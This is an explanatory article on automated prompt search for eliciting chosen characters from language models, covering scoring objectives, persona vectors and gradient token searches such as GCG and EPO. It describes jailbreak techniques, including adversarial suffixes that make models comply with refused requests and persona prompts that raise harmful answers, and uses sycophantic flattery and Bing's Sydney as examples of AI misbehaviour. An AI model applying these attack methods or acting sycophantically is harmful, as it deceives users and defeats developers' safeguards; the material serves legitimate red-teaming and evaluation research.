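# Automated prompt search for eliciting a chosen character from a language model, and whether its cost measures reachability

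## What it means to search for a character

Automated prompt search for a character means using a program to find an input that makes a language model answer as a character other than its usual one. The character may be harmless, such as a pirate or a weary schoolteacher, or it may be one that the model's developer has tried to train away. In either case, researchers would like to know how easily the model can be made to adopt it. A search produces figures that seem to measure this, such as the length of the prompt that worked, the number of attempts before it and the computing time. It is much easier to collect these figures than to determine whether they describe the model or only the quality of the search.

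### Tokens, prompts and the default assistant

A large language model processes text as tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A chatbot writes all its responses this way. Because the picks are random, the same prompt can produce different responses.

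A language model receives a conversation as one long string, with markers showing where each part begins. The system prompt usually comes first and holds standing instructions. The user prompt holds what the person typed, and a last marker opens the assistant's turn, from which the model continues. The simplest way to ask for a character is to describe it in the system prompt and put the request in the user prompt, as a baseline in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) does. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, has no separate place for a system prompt, so *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) puts the description at the start of the user's message.

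Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well how documents continue. Those documents include novels, interviews and forum arguments. Predicting dialogue well requires accounting for who is speaking, since a teenager and a tax lawyer would finish the same sentence differently. In post-training, developers adjust the weights again on dialogues between a user and an assistant, making helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. The result is the default assistant, the character a chat model shows when no prompt asks for another.

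In the influential paper *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argue that post-training selects and refines one of the characters a model learned in pre-training. The formal version starts from a probability distribution over characters, learned in pre-training, and treats each post-training example as evidence. Characters who would plausibly give the assistant's reply in that example become more probable, and the others become less so. The result is still a distribution, and the text of a conversation narrows it further while the model runs. A prompt therefore has roughly the same effect on one conversation, without changing the model's weights, as training has on all of them. Marks and colleagues explain one known attack this way, arguing that a prompt filled with invented exchanges in which the assistant complies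 with every request is overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies.

The best-known example of an alternative character dates from February 2023, when Microsoft opened a preview of a chat mode for its search engine Bing. In long conversations the chatbot could lapse from its brisk manner into a moody and possessive one, which became known as Sydney, after an internal code name. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it declared love for him and insisted that he did not love his spouse. According to GeekWire, he wrote that the encounter unsettled him so deeply that he could not sleep. Microsoft offered two explanations in *The new Bing & Edge*: sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model at times reflected the tone in which people addressed it. On either explanation, the same weights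 produced both the polite and the strange answers, and the difference came from the accumulated text.

Measurements on open models partly fit the selection account. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three chat models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They used five system prompts for each role and asked 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. A second model, the judge, rated how fully each response took on the role. At least 189 of the 275 roles passed their filter on every model, judging by the size of the data sets they kept. But a role needed only ten adequate responses out of 1,200 to pass, so the result shows that prompting can elicit these characters, but not that it does so easily.

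The contrast is sharper when prompts assign a character likely to go along with harmful requests. On 1,100 pairs of such prompts and questions, the three models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default. They also compared Gemma 2 27B before and after post-training and found that the main dimensions along which characters differ inside the model were nearly identical. The version from before post-training only processed responses written by the finished model, so the comparison shows that it represented the differences between characters, but not whether it would have produced them.

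Programs can find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with requests it normally refuses. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string is evidence about the assistant's character. They suspect that it exploits something like a bug and disrupts the model's portrayal of the character. If they are right, the account does not cover these cases, and a search can score well without finding a character.

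### The search problem

Sydney surfaced by accident. A search tries to produce such a shift on purpose, in a target model whose weights stay fixed. Write *x* for the prompt, *Q* for a set of questions, *y* for a response, and *s(q, y)* for a score between 0 and 1 that states how strongly response *y* to question *q* shows the character. The value of a prompt is its expected score, averaged over the questions:

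*J(x)* = (1/|*Q*|) · Σ E[*s(q, y)*], summed over every *q* in *Q*, with *y* drawn from *p(y | x, q)*

Here *p(y | x, q)* is the probability that the target gives response *y* given prompt *x* and question *q*, and E is the average over random draws. The search looks for the *x* that maximises *J(x)*. The expected score follows *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which is about removing characters from a model's weights. The search for a maximising prompt against a fixed target follows *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025).

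A tester averages several responses to each question because a single response can show the character by luck. The tester also averages across many different questions because a character is a stable pattern across them, which a single question cannot reveal. Suppose the character is a gloomy lighthouse keeper. A prompt that scores 0.9 on questions about the sea and 0.1 on an equal number of questions about cooking averages 0.5, but it elicits something closer to a habit of talking about the sea than to a character.

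A search can also miss a character because of the choice of questions. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had injected with personas. Some personas appeared only under prompts closely aligned with them, so a narrow set of questions would have missed them. Others appeared weakly, and a wider set of questions is unlikely to help with those.

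For some characters the maximisation is trivial because a plain request is enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scores about 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 when a system prompt tells it to be impolite, a figure derived from the forgetting score in Li, Shi and colleagues. A search becomes worthwhile when the plain request fails because the model refuses or only partly adopts the character. Lu and colleagues found partial adoption with roles close to the default, such as lawyer or debugger, where the models typically took on the job but still introduced themselves as language models. A search is also useful when the character has no convenient name, or when the researcher wants to know whether it appears without being named.

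### Why trying every prompt fails

Testing every prompt and keeping the best is the obvious method, but it is infeasible even for prompts of eight tokens, about one short sentence. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an assumed but realistic size, there are 128,000 prompts of one token, about 16 billion of two, and 128,000⁸, or about 7 × 10⁴⁰, of eight. Each test requires running the target on every question in *Q*. Even a machine that ran a billion tests every second would need more than a hundred trillion times the present age of the universe to test all the eight-token prompts.

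That number counts all possible strings, without showing how many would bring the character out. If one string in a thousand did, random guessing would need about a thousand tries on average, however many strings there were in total. Often many different prompts work. For a target that should produce a fixed phrase, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues note that one prompt can order the model to repeat the phrase, and another can supply the opening words of a familiar sentence that ends with it. Nobody knows in advance what share of strings will work for a given character, so the size of the space can't be used to estimate how hard the character is to reach, though it does explain why a search needs guidance.

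Three families of method supply that guidance, and they differ in what they must see of the target.

- Gradient-guided token search swaps tokens in a string and picks promising swaps from gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the score, so it needs access to the target's weights.
- An attacker model is a language model that writes prompts in ordinary language and revises them in the light of the target's responses, which are all it needs to see.
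- A trained investigator is a language model that has learned from many earlier cases to write a prompt for whatever behaviour its user specifies, and its training needs a large stock of the target's responses and, in Li, Chowdhury and colleagues' method for exact strings, the probabilities that the target assigns to them.

### Three meanings of "reachable"

People who call a character reachable may mean that some prompt elicits it, that a given search finds such a prompt within a budget, or that ordinary users encounter it. Evidence for one of these claims can give almost no support to another.

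Existence is the weakest of them. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines an output as reachable from a given text if some input steers the model to it. The paper tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, which are now old and small, with single tokens as the goal. Prompts of at most ten tokens made the model produce the actual next token in a Wikipedia passage at least 97% of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes turned one of the least likely next tokens into the most likely. A low starting probability is therefore poor evidence that no prompt exists. For a whole character, showing that a prompt exists is even less informative if prompts can be any length, because a long enough prompt can dictate the character's answers word for word.

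An experiment can measure whether a search succeeds within a budget, though the result depends on the search as well as on the model. A failed search does not show that a character is unreachable, because the prompts a search finds set only a lower bound on what is reachable, as Bhargava and colleagues point out for their own experiments. A claim that a character is out of reach also depends on which prompts it covers. Li, Shi and colleagues call a character inaccessible when its expected score stays at or below a chosen tolerance for every prompt and question in stated sets. Their prompts are system prompts that describe the character and ask for it, so the definition does not cover strings of gibberish or long, emotional conversations. They test inaccessibility by combining each of five instructions not used in the editing with each of 50 new questions.

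The public mostly cares whether ordinary users will encounter the character. Microsoft defended Bing on these grounds, saying that the off-tone replies came from a scenario that "requires a lot of prompting so most of you won't run into it". In another post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, and reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if that count includes Bing's replies, 50 messages contain more than 15 questions, so at least about 1% of conversations had run long enough for the trouble Microsoft described. The figure doesn't show how many of those turned strange. The cap made Sydney rarer in everyday use, but some people still brought the character out with specially built prompts.

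Lu and colleagues studied everyday use more systematically by having other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four subjects. They measured how far the target's internal activity moved from its default. It stayed close in coding and writing help, but in all three targets it moved well away in therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody was trying to break the model's default behavior. The users were simulated, and a model that leaves its default has not necessarily taken on any particular character. Still, the result makes it likely that some characters are easier to meet in an emotional conversation than the difficulty of searching for a short prompt would suggest. A search can also make a character seem easier to meet than it is, by quickly finding an odd string that no user would type.

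Measuring reachability therefore requires specifying the score that counts as success, the search method and the budget. The researcher first turns the character into a score that a program can compute, then chooses a search method that suits the available access to the target model and runs it. The winning prompt should be tested on fresh questions, since a prompt can score high through a trick without eliciting the character. The researcher can then count the tokens, queries and compute used, and consider whether the totals describe the target model or the search.

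## Turning a character into something a search can score

A search needs a program that can compute the score *s(q, y)* of a response, or a proxy for it. Researchers have used four kinds of objective: the probability of a fixed opening sentence, a judge's rating against a written rubric, similarity to a reference that already shows the character, and a measurement of the target's internal activations.

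A sycophantic adviser is a useful test case. It endorses whatever the user has already decided and flatters them for it. If one user plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant and another has just turned the same friend down, the adviser tells both that they made a shrewd decision.

### The probability of an opening sentence

The simplest objective takes a sentence with which the character might begin, such as "What a brilliant decision!", and looks for the prompt that makes it most probable. If the sentence consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, its log-probability is a sum over tokens, each conditioned on the ones before it:

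*J*₁*(x)* = (1/|*Q*|) · Σ Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *x*, *q*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁), summed over every *q* in *Q* and every *i* from 1 to *n*

"String elicitation" is Li, Chowdhury and colleagues' term for searching for a prompt that makes a model produce an exact string. It requires the target model's token probabilities, and also its weights if the search uses gradients. Scoring a prompt takes little compute and involves no sampling noise, because one pass through the model gives the probability of the whole string without generating a response.

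The objective scores a single fixed sentence, but a character must hold across questions. A prompt that orders the model to begin every reply with "What a brilliant decision!" might give that sentence a probability of 0.99, a log-probability of about −0.01, even if blunt and honest advice follows. Another prompt might produce a perfect sycophant that uses that opening only once in a thousand replies, which gives a log-probability of about −6.9. The search would discard the second prompt and keep the first.

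Using a longer text doesn't remove the problem. Li, Shi and colleagues tried to train impoliteness out of Llama-3.1-8B with a method that makes chosen responses less probable. After training, the model predicted only the last 4% of the original rude answers token for token, down from 22%. But its impoliteness score only fell from about 3.8 to about 3.7 out of 4, because it wrote other rude answers instead.

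The same words can also come from different behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim and genuine agreement as echoing a true one. "You're right" may be either, depending on whether the user's claim is true.

### A judge with a rubric

A judge can take the user's claim into account. It is a language model that reads the question, the response and a rubric *R*, and returns the probability that the response satisfies the rubric:

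*J*₂*(x)* = (1/|*Q*|) · Σ E[*p*_judge(yes | *R*, *q*, *y*)], summed over every *q* in *Q*, with *y* drawn from *p(y | x, q)*

Many researchers instead ask the judge for a rating from 0 to 100 and rescale it. The method needs only the target's responses, so it works on a commercial model whose weights are secret. It takes more compute per candidate prompt, since the target must generate full responses and the judge must process them all.

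Whoever writes the rubric must decide what the character is. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that experts agreed most consistently that unwarranted praise is sycophantic, and disagreed about many other candidate behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues could raise or lower praise and agreement inside a model almost independently. A rubric for the adviser should therefore state whether praise alone counts as sycophancy. If it does, the search may return a prompt that makes the model compliment the user and then advise against the restaurant.

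*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) scores each behaviour on six yes-or-no questions, with one point for each favourable answer. One question is whether a normally trained assistant would have given the same response. This matters a great deal for the adviser, because any competent assistant would approve of a sound plan. Another is whether the behaviour itself, apart from tone and vocabulary, differs from a base model's.

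*Fig* (2026) is a system that builds games to elicit behaviours from models. It uses a model to write its rubrics from a fixed definition. The instructions for writing them rule out self-report as sufficient proof, so a response that includes "I'm your biggest fan" but then gives sober advice would not count. They also require the rubric to specify when missing evidence should lead to a null score.

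An average that leaves out null scores can be misleading. Li, Shi and colleagues leave them out, but also have a second judge rate the quality of every response. Two of the training methods they tested seemed to remove impoliteness well, with forgetting scores of 73.7 and 75.0 out of 100. But their quality scores were 1.1 and 1.0 out of 100, which means the model had stopped producing usable text. In a search, the same flaw could favour a prompt that makes most responses unusable but gets a high average from the few that remain. Requiring a minimum level of coherence, or counting nulls as failures, prevents this.

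Judges also tend to reward how a response sounds. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Qwen 2.5-7B play games about money while they altered its activations to make it more altruistic or more forgiving. In a game where the model owed another player an apology, the strongest alteration tripled the judge's altruism ratings but raised the money offered by only half. In a game of trust after a betrayal, the ratings for forgiveness went up while the choices became less forgiving. The model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of about $30. Sun and Zhang altered activations instead of prompts, but the judge rated only text, so a prompt search that maximises such ratings could easily produce the same mismatch between words and choices. For the adviser, it is safer to have the judge extract the recommendation first (invest or don't) and rate the manner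 separately.

Lu and colleagues compared the judge's harm labels with a human's on 200 examples and found 91.6% agreement. Sycophancy is probably harder to judge than harm, because it depends on what a frank adviser would have recommended. A search that tries thousands of prompts will also tend to find some that score well because the judge is wrong.

### Closeness to a reference

A researcher who already has a sycophantic adviser can skip the description and look for a prompt that makes the target respond as the adviser does. The reference may be a model that the researcher has fine-tuned, or the target itself under a long prompt that works. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Write *P\*(y | q)* for the reference's probability of response *y*:

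*J*₃*(x)* = −(1/|*Q*|) · Σ E[log *P\*(y | q)* − log *p(y | x, q)*], summed over every *q* in *Q*, with *y* drawn from *P\**

Suppose the only possible replies to "Should I invest?" are yes and no, and the reference says yes 90% of the time while the default assistant says yes 30% of the time. The divergence is 0.79. A prompt that raises the target's share of yes to 80% reduces it to 0.04. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) uses this measure to search for prompts that function like a given one, and many of the prompts it found are unintelligible to people. For real responses, the divergence is a sum of one term per token, which a program can estimate from sampled responses. *Prompt Baking* (2024) does this for a related purpose.

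The first term in the formula, log *P\*(y | q)*, doesn't depend on the prompt, so maximising *J*₃ is the same as maximising the average log-probability of the reference's responses. This is the opening-sentence objective with many complete responses to every question instead of one sentence, which fixes that objective's worst fault. The search again requires access to the target's token probabilities, along with a stock of responses from the reference.

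The typical error is to copy features of the reference other than its character. The divergence counts every token, so a prompt scores better for matching the reference's length, layout and favourite phrases as well as its sycophancy. The character may account for very little of the total. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) measured the divergence between two models with opposite behaviours and found it lower over neutral text than after a sentence that displayed the bad behaviour. If the adviser's questions are mostly about boiling points, the divergence gives the search almost no information about sycophancy.

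Many prompts may also be nearly tied for best. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) computed the divergence for every prompt up to a set length, using small models that predict binary sequences, and found many prompts with almost equal values close to the optimum. It is uncertain whether this holds for large language models. If it does, chance partly determines which prompt a search returns, and perhaps how long that prompt is.

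This objective also requires a reference that already shows the character. If the reference is the target model under another prompt, that prompt already elicits the adviser, so the search can only look for a different one, perhaps one that is shorter or omits the word "sycophantic". If the reference is a fine-tuned model, there may be no prompt that makes the target match it.

### Projection onto a persona vector

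As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that goes with a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the standard recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe and reuse. Five pairs of system prompts ask for the trait and for its absence, and the model answers 20 questions under each prompt, giving 200 responses. For each response, a program averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens. The vector is the difference between two means:

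*v* = (mean activation over responses that show the trait) − (mean activation over responses that don't)

The means should cover only responses that did what the prompt asked. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, for instance, keep only those that a judge rates as both coherent and true to the instruction. The search objective is then the average length of the target's activations along this direction:

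*J*₄*(x)* = (1/|*Q*|) · Σ E[⟨*h(x, q, y)*, *v*⟩ / ‖*v*‖], summed over every *q* in *Q*, with *y* drawn from *p(y | x, q)*

Here *h(x, q, y)* is the mean activation over the response and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The method needs access to activations, which in practice means open weights. Some searches save time by reading the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Two examples are RESGA and SAEGA, from *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026).

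Projections generally reflect the trait a prompt asks for. Sun and Zhang found that prompts encouraging altruism raised both the judge's rating and the projection, although prompts encouraging selfishness gave much the same values as no prompt. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), the projection rose linearly as the system prompts asked for more of a trait, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both tests used prompts that openly named or described the trait. A search is a harder test of the measure, because it selects prompts for their high projection and may find some that score highly without eliciting the trait.

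Other evidence comes from steering, or adding the vector to the activations while the model writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits, including sycophancy, at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and these early vectors still steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The results support the view that post-training selects among characters that pre-training has already produced. However, how often responses showed a trait when a prompt asked for it did not track how strongly the vector steered. This matters for measuring reachability, because a model can have an effective direction for a character that prompts seldom bring out.

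A persona vector could steer a model well and still be a bad search objective. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that, for small interventions, infinitely many vectors steer in the same way. Some directions in activation space have no effect on the output, to a first approximation, and adding any of them to a persona vector gives another that steers equivalently. Their experiments agree with the proof. Two methods of extracting a sentiment vector from Llama-3.1-8B gave directions more than a right angle apart (cosine similarity −0.54), but the difference in their effects on the text was negligible. Two such vectors would give quite different projections for the same response, so one could be a much better search objective than the other. Comparing their projections with ratings of prompted responses can show which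 is better, whereas steering tests can't.

A vector may also capture more than the trait it is named for. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, built one for Llama-3-8B, an older small model, by contrasting agreement with disagreement. Steering against agreement reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted their examples by whether the user's claim was true and obtained separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B the two directions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the similarity fell to about 0.07. A vector for the adviser therefore depends heavily on which examples are contrasted and which layer it comes from. A careless choice of either would make the search reward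 prompts that make the model agreeable in general, including when the user is right.

The best-known vector of this kind, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant Axis, measures distance from the default assistant. It is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean over all roles that the model fully adopted. It lies close to the main dimension along which the roles differ, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models they tested. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim a human past or an invented name.

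As a search objective, however, the axis can only show that the model has left its default, not which character it has adopted. Lu and colleagues had the model play a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The model's position on the axis in the first turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variance. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The sycophantic adviser might be hard to detect this way because it remains an assistant in most respects. Lu and colleagues also think a single linear direction probably does not fully capture the assistant.

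The recipe fails for the characters that are hardest to elicit, because it needs responses that show the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits in two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused whenever the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there were no responses to average. They instead took the vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model. Without such a variant, a researcher would first need a prompt that elicits the trait, which is what the search is meant to find.

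### Choosing the questions

All four objectives average over *Q*, so the questions help to define the character. Buchan's results show that a one-sided set can be badly misleading. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and disagreed about as often with the reverse, which shows a stable preference for books. The first result alone would have looked like sycophancy. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took. Buchan grades sycophancy on each topic by the lower of the two agreement rates, which gives roughly 0.1 for books and a high value for cats and dogs. The adviser's question set should likewise pair the user who invests in the restaurant with the user who declines.

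The wording around a question can also affect the model's answers. Across the seven topics that Buchan classed as sycophantic, the model agreed 93% of the time, but the prompt had cast it as a friend in casual conversation and asked for its genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis. Buchan considers this agreement with both sides consistent with compliance elicited by the prompt rather than a stable opinion. If the question template already elicits part of the character, a search will appear to need only a very short prompt to elicit the rest.

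A researcher must also choose between common and tailored questions. Lu and colleagues asked every role the same questions, which makes scores comparable between characters. Li, Shi and colleagues wrote a separate set of 200 questions for each persona, designed to let it show without naming it. Tailored questions make a narrow character easier to detect, but a difference in search cost between two characters may then come from the questions rather than the characters.

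### Choosing the success threshold

To measure the cost of a search, a researcher needs a rule for when it has succeeded, usually that *J(x)* reaches a threshold. But an average of 50 out of 100 can mean that every response is mildly sycophantic or that half of them are extremely so. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by reporting the share of responses that score at least 50. A rule based on that share must specify both the score a response needs and the share of responses that must reach it.

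Raising the threshold can only shrink the set of prompts that pass. The shortest passing prompt therefore stays the same length or gets longer, and a given search needs at least as many attempts as before. The increase need not be the same for every character. Suppose a search draws candidate prompts at random, and compare the adviser with the gloomy lighthouse keeper, using invented numbers for the average number of candidates before one passes:

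| Threshold (out of 100) | Sycophantic adviser | Lighthouse keeper |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 10,000 | 200 |

The adviser is ten times easier to reach than the lighthouse keeper at a threshold of 50 and fifty times harder at 90. This pattern could arise if the default assistant already flatters a little but resists endorsing a ruinous plan, while it plays the lighthouse keeper either fully or not at all. With 20 questions and five responses to each, scoring a candidate takes 100 queries, so reaching the adviser takes 500 queries at a threshold of 50 and a million at 90.

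No threshold is obviously correct. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural to a model if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points with it. They repeat the classification with cutoffs of 65 and 75 for the unsteered score and 5 and 15 for the gain, and advise treating the labels as coarse. Search costs should likewise be reported at several thresholds, chosen before the search begins.

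Sampling noise can make a prompt appear to meet the threshold when it doesn't. Suppose a prompt produces sycophantic advice 60% of the time, and success means at least 80% in a sample of 20 responses. The prompt will pass by luck about 5% of the time, so a search that tries 100 such prompts will almost certainly report a success, although none of them meets the threshold. Sampling 200 responses per prompt reduces the chance of a lucky pass to below one in a million, but takes ten times as many queries. Screening with small samples and then scoring the apparent winners again on fresh responses takes fewer queries, though the reported count should include both rounds.

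## Searching token by token with gradients

A researcher who has the target model's weights can compute gradients with a backward pass and use them to choose which tokens to try. The standard search of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They designed it to find a suffix, a short string of tokens that makes a model comply when added after a request it would normally refuse. The procedure does not require the request to be harmful, so it can also search for a suffix that elicits a chosen character.

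### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

The simplest objective is the probability of an opening sentence. In the sycophantic adviser's case, a user writes that he is about to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. The program adds 20 tokens after his message, perhaps initially the letter x repeated 20 times, and searches for the suffix that makes the reply most likely to open with "What a brilliant decision!" The loss *L* is the negative log-probability of that sentence, so lower is better.

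Tokens are discrete, which seems to rule out gradients. No token is 1% "friend" and 99% "x", so there is no small change to measure. The way around this lies in how a model takes in its input. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by looking up one row of a table. Looking up row *v* gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in place *v* and 0 everywhere else, as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) explain in *ADAPT*. A lookup has no slope, but a multiplication does. The program can therefore compute how fast the loss would change if the entry for any other token rose slightly above 0. Write *g(i, v)* for that gradient at position *i* and token *v*. The estimated effect of replacing the current token *u* with *v* is then

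*L*(after the swap) ≈ *L*(now) + *g(i, v)* − *g(i, u)*

One backward pass gives *g* for every position and every token. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000, it estimates the effect of 2.56 million possible swaps. GCG then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradients for the current suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the most negative gradients, which promise the largest drop in the loss.
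3. Make *B* candidates, each a copy of the current suffix in which a random token from the shortlist replaces the token at one random position.
4. Compute the true loss of all *B* candidates and make the best one the new suffix.

The algorithm, as Zou and colleagues wrote it, replaces the current suffix with the best candidate even if that candidate is worse, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

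*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 2023 settings of 20 tokens, *k* = 256 and *B* = 512, but runs 100 steps instead of 500. Each step shortlists 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps and tests 512 of them. The search evaluates 512 × 100 = 51,200 candidates in total, out of about 10¹⁰² possible strings of 20 tokens. Each evaluation is a single pass through the model, which takes less compute than a query.

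A character must hold across many questions, which multiplies the computation. The program adds up the gradients and losses over all the questions, so with 20 questions the same 51,200 candidates take about a million evaluations. When Ho and colleagues searched for one suffix that worked on 20 documents, they ran 500 steps with 256 candidates per step, or 2.56 million evaluations. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. Ho and colleagues tried both schedules, and on two of their three models, using all the documents from the start worked better. They think their test for adding a new document was too strict and held the search back.

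GCG's original results show how much the choice of search matters. One test measured how often it could make a model output an exact string that the model would not produce on request. It succeeded on 88 of 100 strings with Vicuna-7B and 57 of 100 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, succeeded on 25 and 3 with the same suffix length, shortlist size, number of candidates and number of steps. The main difference was that AutoPrompt picked one position in advance at each step and tested swaps only there. Someone who had tested Llama 2 only with AutoPrompt might have concluded that almost no prompt could produce these strings, even though GCG found prompts for more than half of them within the same budget.

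### Why the gradient is only a rough guide

The gradient is a reliable guide only to tiny changes in an embedding, but swapping a token jumps from one embedding to another. Suppose an embedding is a single number *z*, the current token is at *z* = 0, and the loss is 3 − *z* + *z*². At the current token, the loss is 3 and the gradient is −1. For a token at *z* = 2, the gradient estimate of the loss is 1, but the true loss is 5. For a token at *z* = 0.4, the estimate is 2.6 and the true loss is 2.76. Ranking by these estimates puts the token at *z* = 2 first, although swapping it in would raise the loss and swapping in the other would lower it.

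This is why GCG tests its candidates instead of taking the swap with the best gradient. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) notes that these tests are the most time-consuming part of the algorithm. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a search for tokens that models handle badly, considers only replacements near the current token, where the estimate is more accurate. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a learned prediction of it. An inexact gradient is acceptable there because it is used only to shortlist candidates, and the final choice is still based on their true loss.

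Methods that rely more heavily on the gradient have done badly. PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens, failed to elicit any of the 100 strings from either model that Zou and colleagues tested.

A search that changes one token at a time can also get stuck. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) gives the example of an important word made of two tokens. Swapping either token alone produces nonsense, so the search keeps the original word even if swapping both would help. Where the search gets stuck depends on where it started. Thompson and colleagues ran 60 searches for prompts that strongly activate a neuron in Pythia-12B, an open model. The neuron responds to phrases such as "for example". The runs differed only in their random starting prompts, but the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Cardoso and colleagues had similar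 trouble when they used GCG to search for prompts that activate single features. Their own method therefore starts by building several groups of prompts from likely next words, and keeps the groups separate so that one early success doesn't replace the rest.

Other searches give much steadier results. When Ho and colleagues repeated theirs with different random seeds, their success rates varied by only 0.4 to 2 percentage points. But each rate is an average over at least 180 separate searches, nearly all of which succeeded, so luck in individual searches had little effect on it. A researcher looking for one difficult character is closer to Thompson and colleagues' position, where a single failed run is very weak evidence that the character is hard to reach.

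### Trading effect against fluency

GCG has no reason to prefer readable text, and it seldom returns any. Thompson and colleagues add a fluency penalty. Let *f(x)* be any score that has a gradient, and let *C(x)* be the prompt's cross-entropy, which is high when a language model *m* gives its tokens low probability:

*C(x)* = −(1/*n*) · Σ log *m*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁), summed over the *n* tokens of the prompt

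The search then maximises *f(x)* − λ · *C(x)*, where λ sets how heavily the search penalises gibberish. For the "for example" neuron, one of the prompts it found was "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, close to the average of 3.7 for ordinary text of that length. A garbled prompt reached an activation of 10.16, but its cross-entropy was 8.16. The garbled prompt scores higher only when λ is below about 0.6.

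Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) tries several values of λ at once, because the right one is hard to know in advance. It keeps a population of eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. At every iteration it makes 32 variants of each prompt with gradient-guided swaps, pools all 256, and keeps the highest-scoring variant for each λ. A variant of one prompt can therefore replace another prompt. Every 30 iterations, EPO discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the population from it, which helps it avoid getting stuck. It returns a set of prompts in which the stronger ones are less fluent. GCG is the special case with one prompt and λ = 0. With 300 iterations, EPO evaluates 76,800 candidates, and a run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on one GPU.

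Thompson and colleagues also tested how well EPO can push a model's activations along a given direction, which is what a search with a persona vector requires. They chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers. EPO's prompts aligned with these directions better than the best matches in 100 million tokens of existing text. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the existing text did slightly better, so EPO's advantage came from strings unlike ordinary writing. Persona vectors may behave differently, since they come from responses to readable prompts.

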